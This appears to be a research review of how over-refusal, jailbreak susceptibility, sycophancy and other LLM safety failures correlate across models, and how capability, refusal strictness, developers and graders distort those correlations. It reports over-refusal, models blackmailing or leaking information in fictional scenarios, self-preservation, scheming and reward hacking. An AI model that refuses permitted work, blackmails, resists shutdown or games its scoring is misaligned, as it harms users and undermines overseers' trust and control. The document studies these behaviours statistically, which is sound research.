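In OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer a harmful prompt as acceptance, even if the answer was inaccurate or harmless. In the audit, a harmless answer to a harmful prompt counted as safe. Suppose two models each refuse 60% of harmful prompts, and one answers the rest with harmful instructions while the other answers with warnings or corrections. The models would score the same on OR-Bench but very differently in the audit.

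Among the five shared models, Qwen-1.5-7B answered 15.0% of the harmful prompts by one definition and gave unsafe responses to 4.30% by the other. The graders also differed, so the definition may not account for the whole gap. The five models still ranked in the same order both times, apart from a tie at zero.

*SSP-Bench* also counts harmless answers to harmful prompts as safe and still reports a strong correlation, so this definition alone doesn't remove the trade-off. The definition could still change how particular models are rated. Qwen-2.5-7B looks excellent in the audit, but it might refuse few harmful prompts and answer many of them harmlessly. Under OR-Bench's definition, it would then be a permissive model that fits the usual trade-off.

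#### Unreliable grading

Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to grade every response. The over-refusal rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. On ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges disagreed mostly on responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

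Random errors in a measure weaken its correlation with anything else. The standard formula for this effect, called attenuation, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the share of each measure's variation that is not error. If two judges are equally good and make independent errors, the correlation between them estimates the reliability. For the audit, this gives √(0.990 × 0.356) ≈ 0.59. Even a perfect correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance would then appear as only about 0.59, and a true correlation of 0.89 would appear as about 0.53.

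So unreliable grading could make a strong trade-off look moderate, but it can't easily hide one completely. Dividing the observed 0.032 by 0.59 gives only 0.05. Without Airavata, the same correction raises 0.40 to about 0.67, which is much closer to the other studies. But excluding Airavata because it is the most inconvenient model is hard to justify, since the theory predicts that a model with low sensitivity will be bad at both tasks.

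The ceiling of 0.59 is also only a rough estimate. The 0.356 pools several benchmarks, while the 0.032 comes from OR-Bench alone, where the judges may have agreed more or less often. The true reliability is lower than the judges' agreement suggests if both make the same mistakes, and higher if the Llama judge, whose labels produced the main results, is much better than the Qwen judge.

A human check should have helped to decide this, but the paper's description of it is contradictory. The paper reports that one of the researchers reviewed 50 XSTest responses on which the judges disagreed, and agreed with Llama on 47 and with Qwen on 41. The reviewer could not have agreed with both judges that often if they disagreed on every response. The paper also reports elsewhere that the judges agreed perfectly on XSTest.

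In *SSP-Bench*, two graders ranked the models by safety almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968, but they disagreed widely about how often each model was safe. One grader rated GPT-4o safe on 42.0% of prompts and the other on 92.6%. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so this disagreement would barely have weakened the link between safety and over-refusal.

#### What the data can separate

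The published figures make it unlikely that chance, OR-Bench's hard subset or near-zero harmful compliance alone explains the conflict. Differences between the samples of models are a more likely explanation, and the correlations within the Claude and Gemini families independently support it. The figures don't show how much of the audit's apparent variation in sensitivity is real, because grading errors would also make models on the same trade-off curve appear scattered.

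Al Hasan and Biswas could test the definition without rerunning any models, because their judges labeled refusals and safe answers separately. They could recalculate the correlation using refusals of harmful prompts. If it rose to near 0.89, the treatment of safe answers would be the main cause. If it stayed low, the definition would be a poor explanation. Unreliable grading would probably be a weaker explanation too in that case, because the judges may agree better on refusals than on harm.

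## How do ability and caution distort correlations between safety failures?

Ability and refusal strictness can also create or hide correlations between safety failures, such as jailbreak susceptibility and sycophancy. A worked example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be.

### A correlation without a shared disposition

Suppose a researcher tests many models for jailbreak susceptibility and rule violation. The researcher wants to know whether some models have a disposition, a general tendency acquired in training, that makes them prone to both. Let J be a model's failure rate on the jailbreak test and V its failure rate on the rule test, so higher numbers are worse. C is the model's capability and R is its refusal strictness. All four variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the models, and C and R are independent. Now suppose that:

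J = 0.5C − 0.6R + noise

V = 0.5C − 0.6R + noise

The coefficients 0.5 and −0.6 are loadings, the strength and direction of each influence. J rises with capability because a more capable model completes more of the harmful tasks it attempts. V rises with capability if breaking the rule takes some skill, as when a user persuades an agent to issue a refund that its operator forbids. Both fall with strictness because a stricter model declines more of these requests. The noise in J is independent of the noise in V, and neither equation includes a term for a shared disposition.

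The two failures still correlate. With standardized variables and independent causes, the correlation is the sum of the products of the loadings:

r(J,V) = 0.5 × 0.5 + (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61

A researcher who saw only the 0.61 correlation could easily conclude that the same training flaw makes models vulnerable to jailbreaks and careless about rules.

The usual remedy is a partial correlation, the correlation left between two measures after the linear influence of a third has been removed. To calculate it, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts J from C and keeps the residuals, the differences between each model's actual J and the predicted one. The researcher then does the same for V and correlates the two sets of residuals. A formula gives the same result directly:

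r(J,V | C) = [r(J,V) − r(J,C) × r(V,C)] / √[(1 − r(J,C)²) × (1 − r(V,C)²)]

In the example, r(J,C) and r(V,C) are both 0.5, so controlling for C gives a partial correlation between J and V of (0.61 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.48, down from 0.61. Controlling for capability alone removes only about a fifth of the spurious correlation because strictness produces more of it than capability does.

To control for strictness as well, the researcher applies the formula again to the correlations that remain after removing C. Each failure's correlation with R is then −0.6/√0.75, or about −0.69, which squares to 0.48. The result is (0.48 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0, which is correct because the example contains no shared disposition. This step requires a measure of strictness, so the researcher also has to send each model harmless requests and record how often it refuses them. This over-refusal rate is an imperfect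 measure, because a model that distinguishes poorly between harmful and harmless requests will also refuse many harmless ones.

### A shared disposition without a correlation

Ability can also hide a real connection. Let S be a model's sycophancy, and suppose that weaker models defer to users more often because they are worse at telling when a user is wrong:

S = −0.5C + noise

The correlation between J and S is then 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. It arises only because capability raises one failure and lowers the other, though it looks like a trade-off in which training a model to resist jailbreaks makes it more sycophantic.

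Now add a disposition D, independent of C and R, that makes a model prone to both failures:

J = 0.5C − 0.6R + 0.5D + noise

S = −0.5C + 0.5D + noise

The disposition adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the correlation and capability subtracts 0.25, so the observed correlation is exactly 0. Controlling for capability gives a partial correlation of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. Controlling for strictness as well raises it to 0.46, because strictness adds variation to J that is unrelated to S. If the disposition's loadings were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the observed correlation would be −0.09, even though the disposition would still connect S and J positively.

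| Failures compared | Shared disposition | Observed correlation | Controlling for C | Controlling for C and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and rule violation | None | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks and sycophancy | None | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks and sycophancy | Loadings of 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

### Do more capable models fail more often?

These loadings are illustrative, and the conclusions depend heavily on their signs. For example, if S rose with capability, capability would exaggerate the link between sycophancy and jailbreaks instead of hiding it. Determining the signs requires data on real models.

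The best-known early attempt to measure how capability relates to safety scores is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to 26 chat models with publicly available weights. They standardized the results and calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most across models. This component captured 70.8% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. These scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8×22B. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each of several dozen safety scores.

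Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. More capable models tended to score worse on sycophancy (a correlation of −0.668 with capability) and on three kinds of jailbreak (−0.284 to −0.428). They tended to score better on RuLES, which tests whether models follow simple rules in text scenarios, with correlations from 0.161 on adversarial prompts to 0.416 on straightforward ones.

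Evidence from 2024 therefore gives some support to the example's positive loading for jailbreaks, but the loadings for sycophancy and rule violation have the wrong sign. With the sycophancy and jailbreak figures from *Safetywashing*, capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 between the two failures, compared with −0.25 in the example. This estimate is rough because it puts rank correlations into a linear formula. Adding the same disposition, with loadings of 0.5, would raise the observed correlation to about 0.46 for jailbreaks written by people, and controlling for capability would lower it to 0.35. The same disposition could therefore appear as a correlation of 0 or 0.46, depending on how capability affects the two failures.

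Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse. Jailbreak failures correlated much more strongly with capability in these models (0.62 to 0.79) than in chat models. For harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, the correlation was 0.66 in base models and 0.18 in chat models. These results fit the decomposition of harm into willingness and ability. Without refusal training, models probably differ mainly in ability. Refusal training adds differences in willingness that have little to do with capability.

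#### Newer evidence on the signs

The 2024 sycophancy result matches earlier findings that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer (summarized in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). The two results are not independent, though, because Ren and colleagues reused questions from the earlier work.

Tests with correct answers show the opposite pattern. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found a correlation of −0.73 between accuracy and sycophancy across models, so more accurate models tended to give way to users less often. Factual knowledge can help a model reject a wrong suggestion, but repeating a user's opinion on a question with no agreed answer doesn't necessarily indicate a lack of knowledge. The sign of S may therefore depend on which kind of sycophancy a test measures.

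The pattern has exceptions even on factual questions. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested models in a simulated classroom where a student suggests an answer. The small version of each model was generally swayed more than the full version, but GPT-4.1 was swayed more than GPT-4o, an older and generally less capable model.

For jailbreaks, newer samples suggest that the loading has moved toward zero or become negative. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability by combining scores on two knowledge exams, MMLU and GPQA, and jailbreak safety by putting harmful prompts from StrongREJECT into three jailbreak templates. The correlation between capability and safety was 0.08 among 21 models from 2024 and 2025. It was 0.34 in an expanded sample of 41 models, though the difference between the two samples could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests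 agents' propensity for harmful actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability.

The table reverses signs where necessary, so that a positive number always means that more capable models fail more often.

| Source | Failure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Sycophancy | 0.67 |
| Ren and colleagues | Jailbreaks (three kinds) | 0.28 to 0.43 |
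| Ren and colleagues | Rule violation (three test sets) | −0.42 to −0.16 |
| *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* | Sycophancy on questions with correct answers | −0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues | Jailbreaks (21 models) | −0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues | Jailbreaks (41 models) | −0.34 |
| *PropensityBench* | Harmful propensity | −0.10 |

The later samples may differ from the 2024 one because they include commercial models, whose developers have put a lot of work into refusal training. Whatever the reason, a researcher can't use a loading from one set of models to correct results from another.

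The correlation between accuracy and sycophancy can change sign depending on whether an analysis compares languages or models. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared six languages within each model and counted how often the model abandoned an answer that it had first got right. Models tended to do this more often in the languages where they were more accurate. The correlation between models was negative, so treating every model-language pair as a separate data point would mix two opposite patterns.

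### Pooling weak and strong models

Combining two very different groups of models can create a correlation that exists within neither group. Suppose half the models in a sample are too weak to carry out any harmful task or rule violation, so they score 0% on both tests. The other half average 40% on each test with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and their two scores are unrelated. Across the whole sample the correlation is 0.89, because every model that scores 0% on one test also scores 0% on the other.

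Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *XL-SafetyBench*. They wrote 450 jailbreak prompts for each of ten countries, in the main local language and about local problems, such as rental deposit fraud in South Korea. They tested ten leading models in all ten languages, and 27 local models, each in the language of the country it was built for. Their grader, GPT-5.2, had a separate label for replies that gave no harmful help but were irrelevant or incoherent.

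Some of the weakest models looked very safe. CroissantLLM, a small French model, had an attack success rate of 8.0%, compared with 52.9% for GPT-5.4 on the French prompts. But 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent, and it answered only 21.6% of the questions correctly on a four-option multiple-choice exam, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had to exclude 100 of its 450 responses, mostly because the prompts were too long for it. Kumru-2B, a Turkish model, had an attack success rate of 17.6% and also scored close to chance on the exam.

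A model with high general ability can still give incoherent replies. SOLAR-100B, a Korean model, answered 82.0% of the exam questions correctly, yet a third of its replies to the jailbreak prompts were irrelevant or incoherent. Controlling for its exam score would not have corrected for those replies.

#### From −0.47 to −0.03

Choi and colleagues also gave the ten leading models 500 exam questions in each language. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, accuracy and attack success had a correlation of −0.47. This seems to suggest that a model is easier to jailbreak in languages it knows less well.

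The researchers then removed each model's average and each language's average. The remaining variation shows whether a model is unusually vulnerable in the languages where it is unusually inaccurate, given how hard each language is for models in general. The correlation fell to −0.03, so the data show no sign of this pattern.

Most of the original correlation probably came from differences between models. Average attack success ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3 across models, but only from 34.5% to 57.0% across languages. The 100 data points therefore provide little more information about this relationship than ten models would. With ten independent models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −0.47 would be about −0.85 to 0.23.

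Language ability may still matter for jailbreaks despite the correlation of −0.03. Average accuracy ranged only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, and each score had a margin of error of about 3 points. After removing the averages, much of the remaining variation in accuracy may have been chance, which would push any correlation toward zero. Removing each model's average also removes the effects of its overall capability, safety training and strictness, so the result can't show whether capability makes some models safer than others.

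A few extreme models also explain much of another correlation in the study, which tested whether models pointed out cultural mistakes in everyday requests, such as an offensive gift. Across the ten models, attack success and cultural awareness had a correlation of −0.74, so models that were easy to jailbreak also tended to miss cultural mistakes. The correlation weakened to −0.27 without the three open-weight models, two of which failed almost everywhere. With only seven models left, the interval around −0.27 runs from about −0.85 to 0.61, which is too wide to show that the relationship disappears. But the −0.74 is also poor evidence of a general link.

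### Floor effects

The ceiling effect in the 21-model audit becomes a floor effect when a test counts failures. If many models score zero, the test's correlation with other tests usually shrinks. In the first example, J and V had a correlation of 0.61. If the models' tendencies stayed the same but the jailbreak test were so easy to resist that half the models scored zero, the correlation would be about 0.52, assuming normally distributed scores. If 90% scored zero, it would be about 0.32.

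Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing jailbreak safety with safety on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for agents. With a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the partial correlation between the two safety scores, controlling for capability, was 0.50. With three templates, no model had a perfect score, and the partial correlation rose to 0.72.

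Scores near 100% cause the same problem. Choi and colleagues compared attack success on types of harm found in every country with attack success on types specific to one country. Attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded 4.3 percentage points more often for the country-specific types. The difference was less than 1 point for Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which failed on more than 90% of all prompts, and for the two Claude models, which rarely failed. A researcher could wrongly conclude that local knowledge makes no difference to those four models, when their attack success rates were too close to 0% or 100% for much of a difference to appear.

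Floor effects can also strengthen correlations. If weak models score zero on both tests because they can't do the tasks, the result is the pooled sample described above. A tester has to know why each model scored zero to tell whether floor effects are strengthening or weakening the correlation.

### What a partial correlation can get wrong

#### The capability score

A partial correlation removes only the ability that the capability score measures. In the example where J and S correlate at −0.25 with no shared disposition, controlling for an error-free capability score removes the whole correlation. If half of the variation in the score is error, the partial correlation is still −0.14. Separately, errors in the safety scores weaken correlations in general.

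Random error in the capability score may matter less than measuring the wrong kind of ability. Wang and colleagues estimated that random error in their exam scores was small compared with the differences between models. But the exams test knowledge, and an agent's harmful results also depend on whether it can use tools and plan. The combined exam score correlated at only 0.60 with success on a set of customer-service tasks that require an agent to act. If success on those tasks were the ability that matters, controlling for the exam score would weaken the spurious correlation only from −0.25 to about −0.18.

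Refusals can also lower the capability score, as they did for Claude Fable 5 on biomedical questions, so the score may partly reflect strictness.

#### Willingness times ability

The linear equations add the effects of capability and strictness, but harmful results depend on willingness multiplied by ability. Take four equally common kinds of model:

| | Strict (willingness 0.1) | Lax (willingness 0.9) |
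|---|---|---|
| Weak (ability 0.1) | 1% harmful results | 9% harmful results |
| Strong (ability 0.9) | 9% harmful results | 81% harmful results |

Being lax adds 8 percentage points for a weak model and 72 for a strong one. A linear equation has to use the same figure for both, and the best fit is 40. It therefore predicts −15% for weak, strict models, which is impossible, and 65% for strong, lax ones. Both predictions are 16 points too low, while those for weak, lax models and strong, strict ones are 16 points too high.

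If a second test worked the same way, it would have the same errors, and the partial correlation between the two tests, controlling for ability and strictness, would be 1 even though nothing else connects them. If each test also had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 16 points, the partial correlation would still be 0.5. Taking logarithms would solve the problem, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, but many models have a failure rate of zero, which has no logarithm.

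#### Too few models

The partial correlation of 0.33 in the example would be hard to detect with the samples researchers usually have. With 20 independent models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.68. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result would require about 70 models.

Small samples can also produce correlations that disappear when more models are tested. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models on AgentHarm and R-Judge, in which models judge whether agents' recorded actions were safe. Models that did less harm on AgentHarm were worse at recognizing harmless records as harmless (a correlation of −0.64), so safer models seemed to be more overcautious. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of them had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

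#### Related models

Standard formulas treat each model as an independent data point, but models from the same developer tend to resemble one another. Suppose a sample has four models from each of five developers, and the scores of any two models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 on each test. The 20 models then give about as much evidence for a link between the tests as eight independent models would.

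Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole developers or model families instead of single models. When Wang and colleagues did so for the partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. The link seems real, but its size is very uncertain. The estimate also uses only the 19 models with a valid AgentHarm result. When the researchers filled in high safety scores for two models that lacked a valid result, the interval included zero.

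The developer may be a confounder. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers still accounted for more than half of the variation in jailbreak safety. A company that works hard on every kind of safety failure will have models with low failure rates on all of them. The company's priorities would then be a real common cause of those low rates, even if no single disposition inside its models produced them.

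#### Shared graders

Two tests may also correlate because they use the same scoring method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 48 benchmarks. Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as being presented as measures of the same thing.

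AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both used graders from OpenAI, which could inflate the correlation between their safety scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm scores with refusal rates judged by Google's Gemini, the partial correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. Strictness doesn't seem to explain the correlation either, since AgentHarm safety was unrelated to over-refusal on XSTest. However, the XSTest comparison covered only 17 models, most of which refused few harmless prompts, so it can't rule out a moderate effect.

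#### Removing a real effect

Sometimes a model is safe because it is capable, as when an agent recognizes planted instructions. The same understanding may help the agent follow its operator's rules. Suppose capability lowers both J and V, with a loading of −0.5 on each, and nothing else connects them. The observed correlation between J and V is then 0.25, and it falls to 0 after controlling for capability.

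A researcher looking for a disposition separate from capability should control for capability and use the correlation of 0. The uncontrolled correlation of 0.25 is more useful to a company choosing a model, because a model that fails one test is more likely to fail the other.

The choice of capability score can make this problem worse. Desai and colleagues suggest that future studies could control for general ability by removing the first principal component of all benchmarks, including the safety ones. But if one disposition affected many of the safety benchmarks, that component would include some of the disposition's effect, and removing it would hide part of what the researcher was trying to measure. Ren and colleagues avoided this by calculating their component from capability tests alone.

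## What have studies of correlated safety failures found?

Studies that test the same models for many safety failures disagree about how strongly the failures correlate. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found a mean correlation of 0.54 between 37 kinds of behavior. It concluded that alignment, which in its test ranges from honesty to accepting shutdown, behaves like a single general trait. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found a mean correlation of 0.107 across OpenAI's models. Both studies looked for a few variables underlying many test scores. Such a variable could be a shared disposition, but it could also be capability, strictness, the developer or the grader.

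### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a way to look for a small number of unmeasured variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between tests. Each test has a loading on each factor, and loadings combine into correlations by the same rule as in the previous section.

Suppose two benchmarks of harmful requests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a factor, and a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests has a loading of −0.7. The two harmful-request benchmarks then correlate at 0.72 with each other, and at −0.63 and −0.56 with the harmless-request benchmark. The factor explains about 65% of the variation, which is the average of the squared loadings, (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49)/3.

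Ren and colleagues measured capability with principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. Both methods will find some pattern even in random numbers, so researchers often run a parallel analysis. They apply the same method to random data of the same size, then keep only the factors from the real data that explain more variance than the random factors usually do.

The calculation doesn't identify what a factor represents. Researchers choose a name by looking at which tests load on it, and the name can be wrong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten ordinary capability benchmarks. If a set of safety tests all depended on capability, they would also produce one strong factor, and a researcher without capability scores might call it "safety". The jailbreak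 and rule tests in the earlier example would load on a common factor because they correlated at 0.61, even though they shared no disposition.

### A factor that looks like strictness

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies factor analysis to 134 models with complete results on eight safety benchmarks. The researchers first gave each model a score on each benchmark, using a method from educational testing that weights some prompts more than others:

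P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's score, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates high-scoring models from low-scoring ones. A model whose score is one unit above a prompt's difficulty passes with probability 0.88 when a is 2, but only 0.62 when a is 0.5. Prompts with a high a therefore count more toward the score.

One factor explained 47% of the variation in these scores, and three explained 77%. The researchers called these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The evidence for the strictness factor comes mainly from three benchmarks. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both sets of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless prompts, were −0.67 and −0.77 respectively.

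If the models differed only in sensitivity, the correlations with OR-Bench-Hard would have been positive, so at least part of the agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench probably comes from differences in strictness.

The three correlations are consistent with strictness explaining either little or nearly all of the agreement. Controlling for OR-Bench-Hard lowers the correlation between the two sets of harmful requests only from 0.89 to 0.79, which suggests that strictness contributes little. But OR-Bench-Hard is an imperfect measure of strictness, because its scores also depend on sensitivity. A single factor with loadings of about 0.88 and 1.0 on the two sets of harmful requests and −0.76 on OR-Bench-Hard would reproduce all three correlations almost exactly. If that factor is strictness, it explains nearly all of the agreement.

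The truthfulness factor had a correlation of only 0.01 with strictness. None of the eight benchmarks tests sycophancy, so this result doesn't show whether a model's refusals are related to its sycophancy. TruthfulQA, one of the two benchmarks that define the factor, asks questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions, without a user pressing for a particular answer. The other, Do-Not-Answer, consists of harmful requests, so even the name "truthfulness" is questionable.

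Differences in capability could also be hiding a correlation, and the study did not measure capability separately. Capability might also explain the odd negative correlation (−0.56) between scores on TruthfulQA and on AHB, a benchmark that tests whether models still refuse harmful requests written in unusual styles. A more capable model may know more facts and also be better at working out what a disguised request is asking for. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

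The contextual harm factor may come from the grading. It is based on a correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks graded by searching for fixed phrases. If some models tend to refuse in words that the phrase lists miss, their scores would fall on both. The researchers are confident only that there are at least two factors, because their statistical criteria disagreed about the third.

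The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. The full set of 192 models includes 36 from Alibaba, and two catalog entries appear to be the same model.

### One general factor?

Petrova and Burden base their much stronger claim on 904 scenarios that put models under pressure, often over several turns. In one sycophancy scenario, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user argues that WeWork and Uber lost money too, and then claims to have raised $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses of 24 models from nine developers from 1 to 5.

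The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variation across the 37 behaviors, and the second explained 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component rarely explained more than about 14%, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. However, 24 models are too few to estimate the 37 loadings precisely.

Sycophancy had a loading of 0.885 and general resistance to adversarial prompts had a loading of 0.800. Instruction hierarchy, which includes following the operator's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, had a loading of only 0.428. In this sample, resistance to sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks appear closely linked, while instruction hierarchy appears more separate.

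Petrova and Burden also discuss whether self-preservation, the only behavior with a negative loading, might reflect a conflict between alignment goals. Its loading was −0.113, and its strongest negative correlation with another behavior was −0.26. With 24 models, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

#### Removing capability

To check whether their general factor was just capability, the researchers compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability benchmarks. For the 19 models with an index score, the correlation was 0.72, so the two share about 52% of their variation.

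They did not recalculate the correlations between behaviors with capability removed, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. A component that explains 60.2% of the variation has a typical loading of √0.602, or about 0.78. If capability is related to the behaviors only through this component, a typical behavior correlates with capability at 0.78 × 0.72, or about 0.56. The partial correlation between two typical behaviors is then:

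(0.54 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) ≈ 0.33

The same method gives estimates for particular pairs. Their starting correlations below are products of the published loadings, not measured correlations.

| Behaviors | Before removing capability | After removing capability |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy and resistance to adversarial prompts | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Sycophancy and instruction hierarchy | 0.38 | 0.25 |
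| Resistance to adversarial prompts and instruction hierarchy | 0.34 | 0.21 |

These estimates assume that the relationships are linear, that the 19 models represent all 24, and that the index measures the relevant kind of ability without error. They are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 0.72 is about 0.39 to 0.89, which corresponds to an adjusted correlation of 0.49 to 0.13 for a typical pair.

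If the central estimate is about right, capability explains a good part of the general factor. A shared disposition is one possible explanation for the rest.

#### Developers, graders and caution

The developer may be a confounder here too. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variation in overall score among the 24 models, as calculated from the published scores. Assigning the models to developers at random would be expected to give about 35%. All three Anthropic models are in the top four, and all three Mistral models are at the bottom.

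A general factor in this sample could therefore be mostly a ranking of developers. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across many objectives could produce the correlations without a single underlying trait.

Using Claude as the judge may also have raised the correlations. If a fifth of the variation in every score came from Claude's general impression of a model's style, that alone would add 0.20 to every correlation. Judges from OpenAI and Google also rated Claude models higher than the others, by about the same margin as Claude did, which is fairly convincing evidence that Claude wasn't favoring its own models. But judges from different companies may still give higher scores to the same style.

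Human raters mostly agreed with Claude's scores (a correlation of 0.84), but agreed with it much less about which specific failures had occurred (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The low agreement matters because the 37 behaviors are distinct only if the judge keeps their criteria separate.

Strictness could also explain the correlation, because over-refusal is not among the 37 behaviors. A model that was suspicious of every user might do well on sycophancy, privacy and resistance to manipulation all at once. Helpfulness is part of the scoring rubric, which should limit this effect.

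### Weaker links in other samples

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many public and internal tests, including tests of sycophancy, scheming, factual accuracy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The mean correlation was 0.107, which is small but higher than chance would produce. The first component explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with at most about 21% in shuffled data.

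Wang and colleagues also found little common structure among benchmarks. Across 18 models, the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and parallel analysis retained no factors.

| | Petrova and Burden | Jagadeesh and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 24 from nine developers | OpenAI models only | 18 from eight developers |
| Graders | One judge for everything | Many | Rules, a language model and self-judgment |
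| Typical correlation | 0.54 (mean) | 0.107 (mean) | 0.22 (median) |
| Common structure | First component explains 60.2% | First component explains 28.2% | No factor retained |

Differences between companies may have produced much of Petrova and Burden's factor, which would explain the low correlations among OpenAI's models. But a single company's models may also differ less in every respect, including the strength of any disposition they share, and that would weaken the correlations too. Both studies with weak correlations used a variety of graders, which is another plausible reason for them.

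One model in the comparison by Wang and colleagues shows how inability or caution can distort the results. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, 0.89 out of 1. Yet it resisted only 32% of the planted instructions in InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, and recognized only 4% of harmless agent records as harmless. It also scored 30.4% on a difficult four-option science exam, not far above guessing. The AgentHarm score measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, not whether it refused, so this small model may have scored well because it could not do the tasks. It may also have been very cautious, since it called almost every record unsafe.

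More capable models also behave better on some tests and worse on others. Petrova and Burden found that more capable models behaved better, but Wang and colleagues found the reverse in fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak information. Avoiding those actions correlated at −0.44 with scores on knowledge exams. A general factor found in one set of tests may therefore disappear when researchers add tests on which capability has the opposite effect.

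### One factor for many kinds of refusal

The evidence for a single factor is stronger when every test measures harmful compliance. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations from five families on harmful requests in ten languages, covering 18 kinds of harm. Each configuration responded to each prompt ten times, for a total of about 1.9 million responses.

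The largest factor explained 7.37 times as much variation as the next one, above the threshold of 3 that the researchers had set for treating refusal as a single dimension. On a different set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. They conclude that models refuse different types of harmful requests mainly through a shared mechanism, and cite research on models' internal activations that also suggests this.

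Models may have given some of the harmless replies in languages such as Swahili or Javanese because they didn't understand the prompt, as with the small models that Nawal and colleagues studied. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the Grok family, the only one that showed signs of it. About 2.2% of the responses came from a failure to understand the prompt, and correcting for them changed the jailbreak rates by less than 1%.

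Strictness remains a problem, since the study had no harmless requests. Differences in strictness alone could produce one factor.

The 61 configurations also come from only about 16 base models, most of them run at several settings for output randomness. Jailbreak success ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, with the highest rates in the Grok family. Combining one unusually permissive family with several stricter ones could make the single factor look stronger than it is within any family.

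### Failures in the same response

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.36 between sycophancy and refusal failure across 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini. Responses with more flattery or agreement also tended to comply more. Because the correlation was calculated across responses rather than models, it doesn't directly show whether more sycophantic models also comply more.

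Flattery and harmful help can be correlated across responses even when models don't differ. Suppose eight identical models all flatter the user and give harmful help on the same tenth of the prompts, and do neither on the rest. The correlation across responses is 1, but a model's sycophancy score can't be used to tell whether it is more vulnerable than the others. With eight real models, a correlation between their average scores on the two behaviors would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

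Keough pooled results from three prompting conditions, which may have raised the 0.36 correlation. Each model answered 350 prompts without special instructions, with a short instruction to put truth above agreement, and with a longer set of reasoning steps. Without instructions, the mean sycophancy score was 2.21 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the models declined or challenged 87.7% of the prompts. With the short instruction, the mean score was 1.16, and the models declined or challenged 99.9%. Pooling the conditions would create a correlation even if sycophancy and compliance were unrelated within each one.

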